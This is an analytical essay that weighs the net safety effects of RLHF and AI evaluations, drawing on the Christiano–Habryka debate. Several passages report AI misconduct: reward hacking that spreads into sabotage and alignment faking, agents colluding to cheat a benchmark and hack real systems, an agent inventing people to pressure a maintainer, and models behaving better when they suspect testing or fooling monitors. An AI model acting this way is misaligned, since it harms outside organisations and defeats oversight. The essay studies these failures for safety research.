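In Trammell's example without a limit, doubling the safety work from 2 to 4 would cut H from 0.5 to 0.25 if the developer kept C at 1. The developer instead raises C to 3, which brings H to 0.75. Bolder use adds 0.5 to H, twice the 0.25 that the safety work removed, so the offset is 200%. With a limit of 2 on C, the offset is 100%, and with a limit of 1 it is zero.

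The invented account from earlier had 100 units of hazard removed, 5 units of direct harm and 40 units from acceleration. Before any behavioural response, the technique therefore lowers H by 55 units. Different offsets give these totals:

| Situation | Offset | Behavioural response | Change in H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers already at their limit | 0% | 0 | −55 |
| Original example | 15% | +15 | −40 |
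| Break-even | 55% | +55 | 0 |
| Developers use up the whole benefit | 100% | +100 | +45 |
| Developers go much further than before | 200% | +200 | +145 |

The break-even offset is below 100% because the technique also has to make up for its direct harm and acceleration. If each month of acceleration does more harm, even a small offset could make the technique harmful on net.

An average can hide how much a technique's effect depends on the developer's situation. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the technique mainly affects systems that developers would release anyway, with an offset of 10%, and a 40% chance that it leads them to release a withheld model, with an offset of 120%. The technique would remove 45 units in the first case and add 65 in the second, but the average offset of 54% makes it appear to have almost no effect. The investigator should report both results, because a funder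 might be able to influence which case occurs, for example by supporting the technique only for systems already in use.

Compensation can also take time. If a technique removes 100 units evenly over 20 months, and developers use up each month's whole benefit from the sixth month onwards, the offset is 75% over the full period but zero over the first five months, so a study that ended then would miss it.

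A developer might also do less safety work of its own when others do more. Trammell treats this separately from risk compensation, but an investigator can include it in the same entry because the developer is still responding to the technique. If a company drops a safeguard that would have removed 20 units, the entry for behavioural response rises by 20.

The best evidence would come from what developers planned before they had the technique. A laboratory could record which models it intends to release, what access it will give them and which safeguards it will use, then compare those plans with what it does once it has the technique. It would also have to ask its staff why any plans changed, because a rival's launch or a customer's demand could have changed them too.

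## The account for RLHF

RLHF passed through several teams and products before anyone made much money from it, and at most of those steps another method might have worked. This account covers the research that OpenAI's safety researchers did from 2017 to 2020 and its later effects, and compares them with a baseline in which other people develop RLHF later.

### From backflips to summaries

Paul Christiano first wrote about the approach in 2015. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), he recalls that most machine learning researchers he spoke to before 2017 thought training AI on human judgements would cost too much to be practical.

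The experiments that Christiano and colleagues published in 2017 showed otherwise. Contractors compared pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and took three to five seconds over each pair. The reward model gave every clip a score and adjusted the scores to fit this formula:

chance that a person prefers clip A = e^(score of A) ÷ (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B))

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) describes training a reward model to predict which of two video clips a person will prefer. If clip A scores one point higher than clip B, people should choose A 73% of the time. About an hour of comparisons was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a goal that is hard to write down as a reward. Other researchers had already trained systems on human comparisons by 2012, though on much simpler tasks. The 2017 paper's contribution was scale, and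 somebody else would probably have scaled the method up as reinforcement learning improved.

Christiano tried RLHF on language models in mid-2017, but the results were too weak to pursue. Geoffrey Irving built a larger team at OpenAI in 2018, which finished its first language project in 2019. A follow-up on summarising text in 2020 made the method look ready for products. These projects gave OpenAI software for running reinforcement learning on large language models and people who knew how to use it. Without them, the company would probably have started later.

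### InstructGPT and supervised training

Ouyang and colleagues compared InstructGPT with less expensive methods, which allows a rough estimate of how much RLHF added. Users could already improve GPT-3's answers by putting examples of good ones in the prompt. Raters preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included such examples. They also preferred InstructGPT 73.4% of the time to a model of the same size trained only to imitate the contractors' answers.

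The formula for comparing clips can split the total gain between the two stages of training. It implies that the difference between two models' scores is the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers one to the other:

InstructGPT over GPT-3 = ln(0.85 ÷ 0.15) = 1.73

InstructGPT over the imitating model = ln(0.734 ÷ 0.266) = 1.02

About three-fifths of the gain therefore came from the rankings and reinforcement learning, and two-fifths from imitation. This split assumes that the separate comparisons fit on one scale. It probably understates what supervised training could have achieved, since the model trained by imitation learned from a single set of answers and nobody corrected its mistakes in further rounds.

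The two stages together used 1.8% of the compute needed to train GPT-3, and imitation alone took only 4.9 petaflop/s-days. A company with a large language model and a few dozen contractors could have afforded either stage.

The safety gains were narrower than the commercial ones. InstructGPT wrote less toxic text than GPT-3 only when it was prompted to be respectful, and it was no less biased. When a customer asked for something harmful, the contractors who produced the training data put helpfulness first.

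### ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. John Schulman, who led its creation, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that his team built it on GPT-3.5, a stronger base model that had finished training early that year. The team found that a conversational format worked well for both the model and the contractors. Most people can imagine how a helpful robot would talk, but few know what it means to complete a text helpfully.

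ChatGPT's training included reinforcement learning. Schulman thought supervised training alone could have come "pretty close" if people had edited the model's answers and retrained it over several rounds, though he said this would not have been easy. One round of training on human-written answers would not have been enough, because a model has trouble imitating text it would never have produced itself.

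Two other OpenAI models give weak evidence on the same question. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate model outputs that reviewers had rated highly, and trained text-davinci-003 with reinforcement learning against a reward model. Christiano considered the difference between them modest. One frequent user agreed that most of the improvement had come with text-davinci-002, while another found ChatGPT clearly better at conversation. Both models learned from people's ratings, so comparing them doesn't show what OpenAI could have done without human feedback.

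Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought a better test was Sydney, the chatbot that Microsoft added to Bing in February 2023. Sydney became notorious for hostile replies. An outsider had guessed that Microsoft trained it without RLHF, and Habryka concluded from this that the best substitute for RLHF produced a product nobody could sell. Another participant blamed poor training data, since Sydney repeated itself in ways that other models trained without RLHF did not.

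A third participant offered an explanation that fits most of this evidence. RLHF may improve good answers only a little but prevent many bad ones, and companies care a great deal about bad answers when they decide whether to release a product. If so, RLHF probably made companies willing to release a chatbot some months sooner, but they would probably have released one eventually without it.

### Reasoning models and agents

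The next step was reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, in which a program replaces the human judge. The program rewards the model for solving a mathematics problem or writing code that passes a set of tests. RLHF Book's *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, a 2026 lecture, places this stage after instruction tuning and RLHF. Developers used this method to build reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, and they now train agents in a similar way on longer tasks.

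RLHF gave laboratories experience with reinforcement learning on language models. According to Schulman, OpenAI's main reinforcement learning effort in 2022 was teaching models to follow instructions. But reasoning models don't depend on human preferences. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a version of R1, directly from the base model with automatic rewards, and it learned to reason at length. RLHF may have saved some laboratories time in building the necessary software, but it shouldn't get credit for everything that reasoning models can do.

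### What the early start was for

Christiano worked on RLHF as a step towards other methods. He expected it to fail for systems whose actions people can't evaluate, and he was more interested in methods that might still work then. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, who may notice flaws that neither system would have pointed out on its own. Such methods also learn from expensive human judgements, so researchers had to get RLHF working before they could build them.

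He also argues that working systems let researchers study failures they could otherwise only predict. A researcher can deliberately train a model with a weak overseer and watch whether it learns to mislead that overseer. Until someone has tried RLHF, it is hard to persuade other scientists to work on a problem that RLHF wouldn't fix. Engineers who have implemented one alignment method will also be better at implementing the next, even if it is quite different.

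These benefits depend on timing in the same way as the harms. Habryka complained that defenders of RLHF had told him both that others would do the work anyway and that their own work made a difference. Under the symmetry rule, defenders cannot apply the first claim only to capability and the second only to safety. Christiano's answer follows the rule, because he claims only that starting RLHF early let researchers start early on what comes after it.

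They may not have gained much from that start. In one reply, a researcher involved in the work concedes that most of the follow-up methods worked poorly even with models as large as GPT-3. The researcher had expected debate and similar methods to need models about a hundred times smaller than they did. Safety researchers could have spent those years on something else and taken up RLHF once companies had developed it. Christiano also accepts that most of the benefits disappear if this approach to alignment can't work.

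### A few days or ten billion dollars

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano argued that RLHF mattered little to AI companies' profits at the time, that imitation worked nearly as well, and that others would have developed RLHF anyway as it became more important.

Habryka replied that ChatGPT alone had probably added about $10 billion to investment in AI capabilities by raising OpenAI's value and setting off a race between Google and Microsoft. He attributed most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF. Anthropic, many of whose staff had come from OpenAI, was the only other laboratory focused on capabilities that had set up RLHF by then.

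Christiano answered that ChatGPT became popular because it was free, easy to use and built for conversation, at a time when few people knew how good language models had become. In his view, the public would have found out by the release of GPT-4 at the latest. He also objected that if every important product, company and decision got this much credit, the total would far exceed all the variation in AI investment.

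To defend the figure, Habryka estimated that the world would invest $200 billion to $500 billion in AI in 2023. He thought this might vary by half depending on conditions, and that half of the variation depended on which products succeeded. Product success would therefore account for $50 billion to $125 billion, and ChatGPT's share of that would be 8% to 20%.

Another argument also favours Habryka. When many independent causes affect investment, their variances add up to the total variance, but their individual effects can add up to much more than the typical variation. The variance is the square of the standard deviation, which measures how far investment usually strays from its average. If the standard deviation is $100 billion, there is room for a hundred independent causes that each move investment by $10 billion:

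100 × 10² = 100²

An effect of $10 billion is therefore not absurd merely because many other things matter too.

Much of the disagreement disappeared once Habryka explained how broadly he was counting investment. By that count, ten billion dollars was an increase of only 2% to 5%, which Christiano said he would probably accept. Christiano guessed that such an increase would bring advanced AI less than a week closer if it lasted one year, and that the release of ChatGPT had brought it one to four weeks closer. Habryka put the effect of the release at eight to sixteen weeks, and thought that money drawn in by ChatGPT was three to five times as likely to advance general AI as other AI investment.

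Long after writing the post, Christiano added a footnote, partly because Habryka and others had read the post so differently. In it, he makes a wild guess that his combined work on RLHF and early language models sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent between 2017 and 2020, and perhaps brought powerful AI a few days closer.

A simple calculation shows how much depends on Habryka's multiplier. Gan assumes that the pace of research rises with the square root of the computing power spent on it. If the same is true of investment, 2% more money makes progress about 1% faster, and 5% makes it about 2.5% faster. The table applies this to a single year and adds the estimates that the two men made directly:

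| What is estimated | Assumption | Time gained |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano's work, 2017–2020 | Progress 0.3% faster for four years | 4 days |
| $10 billion of extra investment | Square-root rule, for one year | 4–9 days |
| The same, with each dollar counted three to five times | Square-root rule, for one year | 11–43 days |
| ChatGPT, according to Christiano | His overall judgement | 1–4 weeks |
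| ChatGPT, according to Habryka | His overall judgement | 8–16 weeks |

The estimate also depends on the total with which the $10 billion is compared. One participant doubted that the largest companies could spend as much as Habryka assumed, and suggested about $50 billion between them. If ChatGPT still added $10 billion to that total, investment rose by 20%, and the square-root rule gives 35 days.

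Habryka's estimate is higher than the calculated figure partly because he expected new investment to attract more investment and competitors to race. He worried most about Google and Microsoft, which he considered less careful than the leading laboratories. Someone else replied that large companies often welcome regulation that smaller rivals can't afford to comply with, and that a sudden wave of new AI products might alarm the public into demanding regulation. These effects are hard to express in weeks.

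Habryka's estimate of eight to sixteen weeks is for ChatGPT as a whole, and he attributed at least half of its impact to RLHF. Half of the twelve-week midpoint is 42 days. This is a reasonable high estimate of the acceleration from RLHF because it does not account for another company releasing a similar chatbot soon afterwards.

### Sycophancy and reward hacking

A model trained on people's approval can learn to seek approval instead of being useful. The best-known result is sycophancy, in which the model flatters users and agrees with them. An update that OpenAI released on 25 April 2025 made GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after its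 release.

OpenAI had added a reward based on whether users clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI as saying that this weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update* reports that ChatGPT's new memory feature made the problem worse. Some expert testers had been uneasy about the way the model talked, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and relied on good results from surrogate endpoints that missed the harm.

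According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so even a rare harm could have affected many people. But only part of that harm belongs in the account for RLHF. Companies adjusted websites to please their users long before RLHF existed, and a company without it might still have selected whichever chatbot people clicked on most. The failure rate of such updates is also hard to estimate from one withdrawal, because OpenAI had made only five major updates to ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o since its launch (Willison, 2025).

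The wider problem is reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing what its trainers wanted, for example by making a program pass its tests without fixing the bug. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this leads to other kinds of misbehavior. Researchers at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on some of the company's real programming tasks. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to cooperate with malicious users, pretend to be aligned and attempt sabotage, which nobody had trained it to do.

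Those rewards came from programming tasks, not from people's preferences, so the experiment is evidence about the step after RLHF. It also tested RLHF as a remedy. Training on ordinary conversations made the model behave well in conversation, but the model still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. This is a more serious concern for the account than flattery, because a developer who tested the model only in conversation would have trusted it too much. More varied safety training helped, and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable stopped the cheating from spreading to other behaviour.

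Sycophancy has hurt people without bringing a catastrophe noticeably closer, and H counts only catastrophes. An investigator should therefore report harm to users separately, alongside the total.

### A day in 2018 and a day near the danger

The harm from acceleration depends on which period it shortens. Suppose RLHF research made ChatGPT and every later model arrive a day earlier. The gaps between these models would stay the same, and only the period before ChatGPT would be shorter. Researchers who learn by studying the newest models would therefore lose one day of work on the weak models available before ChatGPT.

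Such a day was worth little. Christiano points out that few people were doing anything to reduce the risk from AI in 2018, and he expects most of the useful safety work to happen when researchers have systems that are close to being dangerous. The formula for the value of a pause also gives the harm from losing a month. It multiplies the safety knowledge lost by the hazard still ahead, which is 1.386 in Gan's main scenario, and subtracts the danger avoided. Suppose that researchers learned a fiftieth as fast in 2018 as in that scenario, and a tenth as fast in 2023. These fractions are only illustrative, and the models of those years posed so little danger of catastrophe that there is almost nothing to subtract:

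| When the month is lost | Safety knowledge lost | Added to H |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 0.0017 | 0.002 |
| 2023 | 0.0086 | 0.012 |
| Start of the dangerous period | 0.086 | 0.117 |

A month lost in 2018 would then do about one-fiftieth as much harm as a month lost at the start of the dangerous period. A head start from 2018 may also shrink before it matters. For instance, if a shortage of computing power later holds AI back, having the method a week sooner makes no difference.

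This reasoning doesn't apply to work whose progress depends on calendar time. A treaty that takes ten years to negotiate loses one day whenever the acceleration occurred, and loses it at the end, when the negotiators may be close to agreement. A day of acceleration in 2018 therefore does as much harm to that kind of protection as a day much later. Christiano would subtract something from the harm in either case, because he thinks holding RLHF back would have created overhang.

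### Two cases

The low case uses Christiano's guess of four days and a 25% chance of catastrophe. The high case uses the 42 days derived from Habryka's estimate and a 75% chance. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses the same two probabilities, and the same shift of computing power from customers to safety research lowers them from 25% to 14% and from 75% to 51%. H falls by about half in both cases, so it is reasonable to let the benefit of safety knowledge grow in proportion to H.

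Nobody has measured that benefit for RLHF. Suppose that the early start gave safety researchers as much knowledge as ten days of research in Gan's dangerous period, or 0.028 units. Suppose also that direct harm cancels a tenth of the benefit and that bolder use cancels a fifth. In units of one ten-thousandth of H, as before, the accounts are:

| Entry | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard removed | −81 | −392 |
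| Direct harm | +8 | +39 |
| Behavioural response | +16 | +78 |
| Acceleration, at the value of a month in the dangerous period | +22 | +1,147 |
| **Total** | **−35** | **+872** |
| Acceleration, at the value of a month when it occurred | +1 | +165 |
| **Total** | **−56** | **−110** |

The first total uses Gan's value of a month, 0.017 in the low case and 0.083 in the high case. The second uses lower monthly values, the 2018 value for Christiano's four days and the 2023 value for the 42 days from ChatGPT.

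In the low case, RLHF is a net benefit under both figures for the harm done by each day of acceleration. In the high case, it is a large net harm under the higher figure and a modest benefit under the lower one, so the harm per day is the decisive assumption. The probability of catastrophe doesn't decide the sign. Under the higher figure, RLHF removes 166 units with four days of acceleration and a 75% chance of catastrophe, and adds 178 with 42 days and a 25% chance.

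The high case breaks even if a day gained in 2023 does about 24% as much harm as one gained in the dangerous period, compared with the 14% assumed in the table. It would be enough for safety researchers to have learned a sixth as fast in 2023 as in Gan's scenario, instead of a tenth, for the whole benefit to disappear. The benefit would also disappear if about a ninth of all protection depends on the calendar date, which is quite possible.

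The ten-day benefit is just as uncertain. The high case needs about six days of safety knowledge to break even if acceleration is given the lower weight, and 42 if it is given the higher one. If Christiano's approach to alignment can't work, the early start may have taught researchers nothing useful, and even four days of acceleration would then be a small net loss.

The evidence about substitutes makes 42 days look too high. Schulman thought supervised training could have come close, and Christiano's estimate for all of ChatGPT was one to four weeks. Half of the midpoint of that range is about nine days. With that figure and a 75% chance of catastrophe, RLHF would remove 29 units even at the higher rate per day. That is much better than the high case, but too close to zero to be conclusive.

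All of these totals count the acceleration as a one-time head start, not as the lasting increase in speed that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn about. ChatGPT may have caused such an increase by drawing more companies into the race. In Gan's model, each laboratory races harder when it has more rivals. Three competing laboratories get through the dangerous period in 18 months, while a common limit on research would extend it to 69 months. If the competition that ChatGPT set off shortens the 18 months by just 1%, about five days are lost. At the higher rate of harm per day, that adds 149 units of harm and turns the high case's net benefit of 110 into a net harm of 39.

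## The account for evaluations

Unlike RLHF, an evaluation measures a model without changing it, so its benefit comes from what people do with the result. Most of its harm also comes from what people do with the result, though in 2026 several models attacked real computer systems during evaluations.

The account has to separate tests of dangerous capability, tests of alignment (how a model tends to behave), and public benchmarks, which anyone can run and developers use mainly to compare models.

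### When a result changes a decision

A scan that finds an untreatable cancer doesn't lengthen the patient's life, however accurate it is. The expected benefit of testing an AI model likewise depends on whether the result changes what somebody does:

benefit = p × s × a × r

Here p is the chance that the model has the dangerous property, and s is the chance that the test detects it if so. The third factor, a, is how much a positive result raises the chance that the developer adds protection, and r is the hazard that the protection removes. Suppose p is 20%, s is 80%, a is 50 percentage points and r is 300 units, each one ten-thousandth of H as before:

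0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 300 = 24 units

If the developer would have added the protection without the test, or will release the model whatever the result, a is 0 and even a perfect test has no value.

Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, was one of the models that got extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that they could help with biological weapons. Anthropic's policy called for those safeguards in case of doubt, so this is a clear case of a test result triggering a rule.

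Test results and monitoring have also interrupted training. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model in February 2026 after the model began to game its rewards. In April the company froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the tasks for faults, including rewards that a model could earn by cheating. Withheld models, such as those Mills's sources described, are harder to trace to a particular test result.

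Developers do not always act on warnings. OpenAI released its sycophantic version of GPT-4o even though expert testers were uneasy about it. At Anthropic, reviewers dismissed some correct warnings from automated monitors as false alarms, so faulty training tasks stayed in use.

Companies would have made some of these changes anyway for commercial reasons. A model that games its rewards is also a worse product, so an alignment test that exposes this behavior helps the company sell the next model. Under the symmetry rule, an investigator should count neither the safety benefit nor the commercial gain from anything that ordinary product testing would have found.

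Governments and companies increasingly rely on tests to decide when to act. Sixteen AI companies signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Open Philanthropy pointed out that promises to act once a model crosses a threshold depend on accurate tests, and it judged that capability evaluations were not on track for that role. *Coordinated Pausing* also pointed out that nobody had settled what developers should do when a test finds a serious danger. It proposed that all frontier developers pause certain work until they have analysed the danger and taken precautions. In August 2026, Anthropic was still urging the industry to adopt a verifiable way to coordinate its pace.

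### Benchmarks as training targets

An automated test of an AI agent consists of a task, a computer environment and a program that scores the result. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks needs the same three things. A developer can therefore turn a benchmark into training material by using its tasks directly or writing similar ones.

Developers have adopted tests that safety teams built. In 2024, OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, as part of its work on measuring dangerous autonomy. Companies soon quoted their scores on it when they launched new coding models. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 for autonomy using a hard subset of the set and a task from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for catastrophic risks.

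Developers' adoption of a benchmark doesn't prove that it speeds up their progress. Companies that sell coding agents already know from their customers what the agents do badly, so a benchmark speeds them up only if it shows them a weakness sooner or lets them measure progress more cheaply. It is also unclear how directly benchmark results translate into productivity at work, as Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*. If developers train narrowly on the tasks in a safety benchmark, they may gain little real capability, but the benchmark stops being a reliable warning.

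Training on a faulty benchmark can do more damage than training on a sound one. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 of its real training tasks that a model could pass by cheating. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. The same model before this training misbehaved less, as did several of the company's public models. Anthropic therefore suspects that cheating in training contributed to the real incidents of 2026, though it doesn't think this was the only cause.

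### Drawing out a model's full ability

Elicitation means trying to get a model's best performance. Evaluators need it because a model may refuse a dangerous request or fail at first, while a determined attacker would keep trying. In *Safety evaluations and standards for AI*, Barnes describes how her team tested whether a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The team wrote a little code that let the model run programs and act in steps, and also allowed for further training.

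Code of this kind, called scaffolding, also turns a chatbot into an agent that people will pay for. In the debate over *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, one participant cites Voyager, an agent that used a language model to play Minecraft. Its developers removed parts of the scaffolding one at a time and found that they mattered. So an evaluator who finds better scaffolding for a safety test may also have found a way to improve a product.

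How much evaluators advance capabilities by finding an elicitation method depends on how long developers would have taken to find it themselves. Paul Christiano recalls that people independently discovered how to make a model reason in steps several times within two months of GPT-3's release, and that several groups independently built early agent tools. Oliver Habryka thought that a company like OpenAI would mostly train its models to act as agents and would need little elaborate scaffolding. Both points suggest that evaluators bring elicitation methods forward by weeks or less. The exception would be an evaluator with early access to an unreleased model who finds something its developer has missed.

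### Christiano's case for sharing

Christiano wrote *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* in 2023 at the request of ARC Evals, the group that became METR. He argued that telling people what models can and can't do lowers risk, even if it also attracts investment. He reasoned that developers who underestimate a model won't protect it well enough, and that governments react mainly to dangerous abilities they know about. He guessed that realistic improvements in understanding could cut the risk by tens of percent, and that the benefits of sharing were five to ten times the harm from acceleration.

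He had several reasons for thinking that harm was small. People who build language models already know what the models can do, so published results mostly inform outsiders. The companies pushing hardest were also short of computing power and trained staff, and more enthusiasm wouldn't fix those shortages.

He also argued that early investment uses up easy improvements that would otherwise have come later. His guess was that speeding up AI by one day through better agents would slow it by half a day later on, though he considered anything from 0 to 0.9 days reasonable. He valued a later day, when safety research would be more productive, at about twice as much:

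net harm = 1 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = 0

On these figures, the acceleration does no harm, but this depends on the later day being worth more than the earlier one. If the dangerous period has already begun and both days have the same value, half of the harm remains.

The overhang argument is also weaker now. It relied on companies investing billions in larger models but perhaps only millions in agents, which would leave agents with a lot of cheap improvement. Companies now train their models extensively as agents. Christiano also expected agents to work in steps that people could follow, and thought they might become about as useful as people before reward hacking became serious. Habryka replied that there would be more reinforcement learning on whole tasks, which would make agents harder to check, and events since then have favoured Habryka's view.

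Habryka nevertheless agreed that sharing information about capabilities was probably good overall. Another participant pointed out that the case for better public understanding doesn't depend on agents being safe. So the strongest part of Christiano's argument stands, but he called his ratio of five to ten a wild guess, and nobody in the exchange offered a measurement to replace it.

In another reply, one participant worried that companies would compete for the best score on ARC Evals' tests, and suggested publishing only the highest score on each task, without naming the model. ARC Evals had instead published the number of agents that completed each task, which also makes companies harder to compare. A further reply suggested testing only what people would try anyway. Carefully testing a dangerous agent that somebody is about to build gives early warning, but evaluators may create the danger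 themselves if they build a better agent than anybody had planned.

### Attacks on real systems

In July 2026, some of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while the company was running a cybersecurity evaluation called ExploitGym. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined what the agents did. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had found a way to exchange messages and used it to help one another cheat. About 700 of them joined the attack.

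Greenblatt (2026), who took part in the investigation, reports that the agents' most common reason was to learn how ExploitGym scored them so they could trick it. They had already found a way to get the answers but wrongly believed the scoring program would disqualify them for using it. Most of the activity came from an unreleased OpenAI model.

OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July. The company called it an "unprecedented cyber incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). OpenAI has since described plans to isolate its research systems better, monitor agents' reasoning, speed up its work on alignment and centralise its response to incidents. METR's investigation did not cover whether these measures would work.

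The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a partner's test environment was connected to the internet by mistake. In the most serious case, a model took passwords and several hundred rows of data from a company that had the same name as the fictional target. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day the review began, and a later search found a fourth case. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models had attacked a real website in much the same way.

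The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), by contrast, had connected its agents to the internet on purpose. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, one agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI shut down the evaluation within about an hour of discovering the problem and is now adding live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access.

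Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes milder cases. Claude ran commands on a server it should have left alone, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, obtained restricted data and evaded limits on its own browsing. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the effects minimal and notified each agency. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company then cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

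### Counting infections

The evaluation incidents are like infections that patients catch in hospital, because in both cases the harm comes from something meant to help. Hospitals have long had to decide how to count such harm. They count bloodstream infections from catheters per 1,000 days that patients spend with a catheter, because only those patients can get an infection that way.

For evaluations, the rate depends enormously on the denominator:

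| Count | Runs with unauthorised attacks or other actions | Runs or transcripts examined | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first review | 6 | 141,006 | 1 in 23,500 |
| Anthropic, wider review | 7 | 481 million | 1 in 69 million |
| AISI, all seven models | 10 | 122 | 1 in 12 |
| AISI, Mythos 5 only | 9 | 43 | 1 in 5 |
| AISI, GPT-5.6 Sol only | 1 | 35 | 1 in 35 |

Anthropic's wider review found one more bad run than its first, but the rate fell nearly three-thousandfold because the wider review included vast numbers of records from work unrelated to cyberattacks. The AISI figures are much higher because every agent had an attack to carry out and an open connection. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* gives no total from which to calculate a rate for its 18 incidents from capability tests, which METR chose because they were the most interesting.

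The closest equivalent of a catheter-day is an hour in which a capable agent can reach real systems. Runs are a poor substitute because their length varies. In Anthropic's four incidents, each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work. If evaluators doubled the length of every run, the number of incidents per run might double even though the agents were no more dangerous.

Misbehavior also spreads between agents. The 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face were reading one another's messages, so their failures were not independent. At AISI, later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind. An investigator should therefore count groups of linked failures as well as the agents involved in each, and shouldn't treat 9 out of 43 runs as a precise estimate of how often Mythos 5 misbehaves.

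Evaluators had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks, so most of the harm in these incidents probably wouldn't have happened in ordinary use. Anthropic found that the filters on its public model Fable 5 would have blocked the company's three main incidents. The harm therefore belongs in the account for evaluations, even though the tendency to attack came from training.

### Missed dangers and false alarms

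The incidents also showed that Anthropic's evaluations had given false reassurance. The company acknowledged in September that its audits before release had not warned it of misalignment this severe. No test had combined mixed signals about whether the setting was real with a task that had no legitimate solution. Anthropic also withdrew part of its July explanation, which said that its models attacked real systems because they believed they were in a simulation. After further experiments, it concluded that the models had ignored or misread strong evidence that the systems were real. One of its newer monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's written reasoning that nothing was real.

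Small studies can also miss a danger. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend comparing people who have a model with people who have only ordinary tools such as web search. They argue that missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm, so a study should have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that matters. Suppose 5% of novices can complete a harmless stand-in task with web search and 25% can with the model. The study would need about 76 people in each group to have a 95% chance of detecting that difference. With 20 in each, it would miss the difference more than half the time.

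The rarer dangerous models are, the larger the share of a test's alarms that are false. For example, a test might detect 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flag 10% of safe ones. If 20% of models are dangerous, two-thirds of its alarms are correct (16% of all models against 8%). If only 2% are dangerous, about six in seven alarms are false. A false alarm that delays a safe model adds nothing to H directly, but it costs the developer money and keeps a useful product from users. After enough false alarms, people may also ignore a real one, as Anthropic's reviewers did.

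Some models now recognise when they are being tested. Willison quotes Anthropic as saying that it decided not to report full results from one set of alignment tests on Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model often remarked that it was being tested. Upstox reports that Claude Opus 4.6 generally behaved somewhat better when it suspected a test. Anthropic thought it could still find important problems in that model because it also used interpretability tools and evidence from real use.

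The size of the error depends on how often the model is suspicious. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of cases when it thinks the situation is real and in 2% when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test three-quarters of the time, evaluators will observe:

0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2% = 4%

The rate in real use is two and a half times as high. Evaluators can look for such effects by reading the model's reasoning. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes how an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning helped establish that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose.

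A model that suspects it is in a test may behave better in a staged office but worse in a cyber evaluation, where it may treat attacking a network as the exercise. Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation and found that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the setting was simulated, so the experiment can't show how often they would attack a real company.

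### One private test and one public benchmark

The first account is for a test like METR's evaluation of GPT-5, in which outsiders examine an unreleased model for signs that it could escape its developer's control. In this account, the evaluator gives the result only to the developer. The second is for a public benchmark of how well agents program, which a safety team publishes as a warning sign of the same danger. All the effects are invented, but the value of a day comes from Gan's 25% scenario, in which each day of acceleration adds about 5.5 units.

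As calculated above, the private test has a benefit of 24 units. The public benchmark reaches five developers, but none has promised to act on the score, so a high score raises each one's chance of adding protection by only 5 percentage points. That is worth 2.4 units per developer. The private test also gives one developer elicitation methods worth half a day of capabilities progress. The public benchmark advances AI capabilities by five days because developers use it as a training target and it attracts investment.

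| Entry | Private test | Public benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard removed | −24 | −12 |
| Direct harm | +2 | +2 |
| Acceleration | +3 | +28 |
| False reassurance | +4 | +4 |
| **Total** | **−15** | **+22** |

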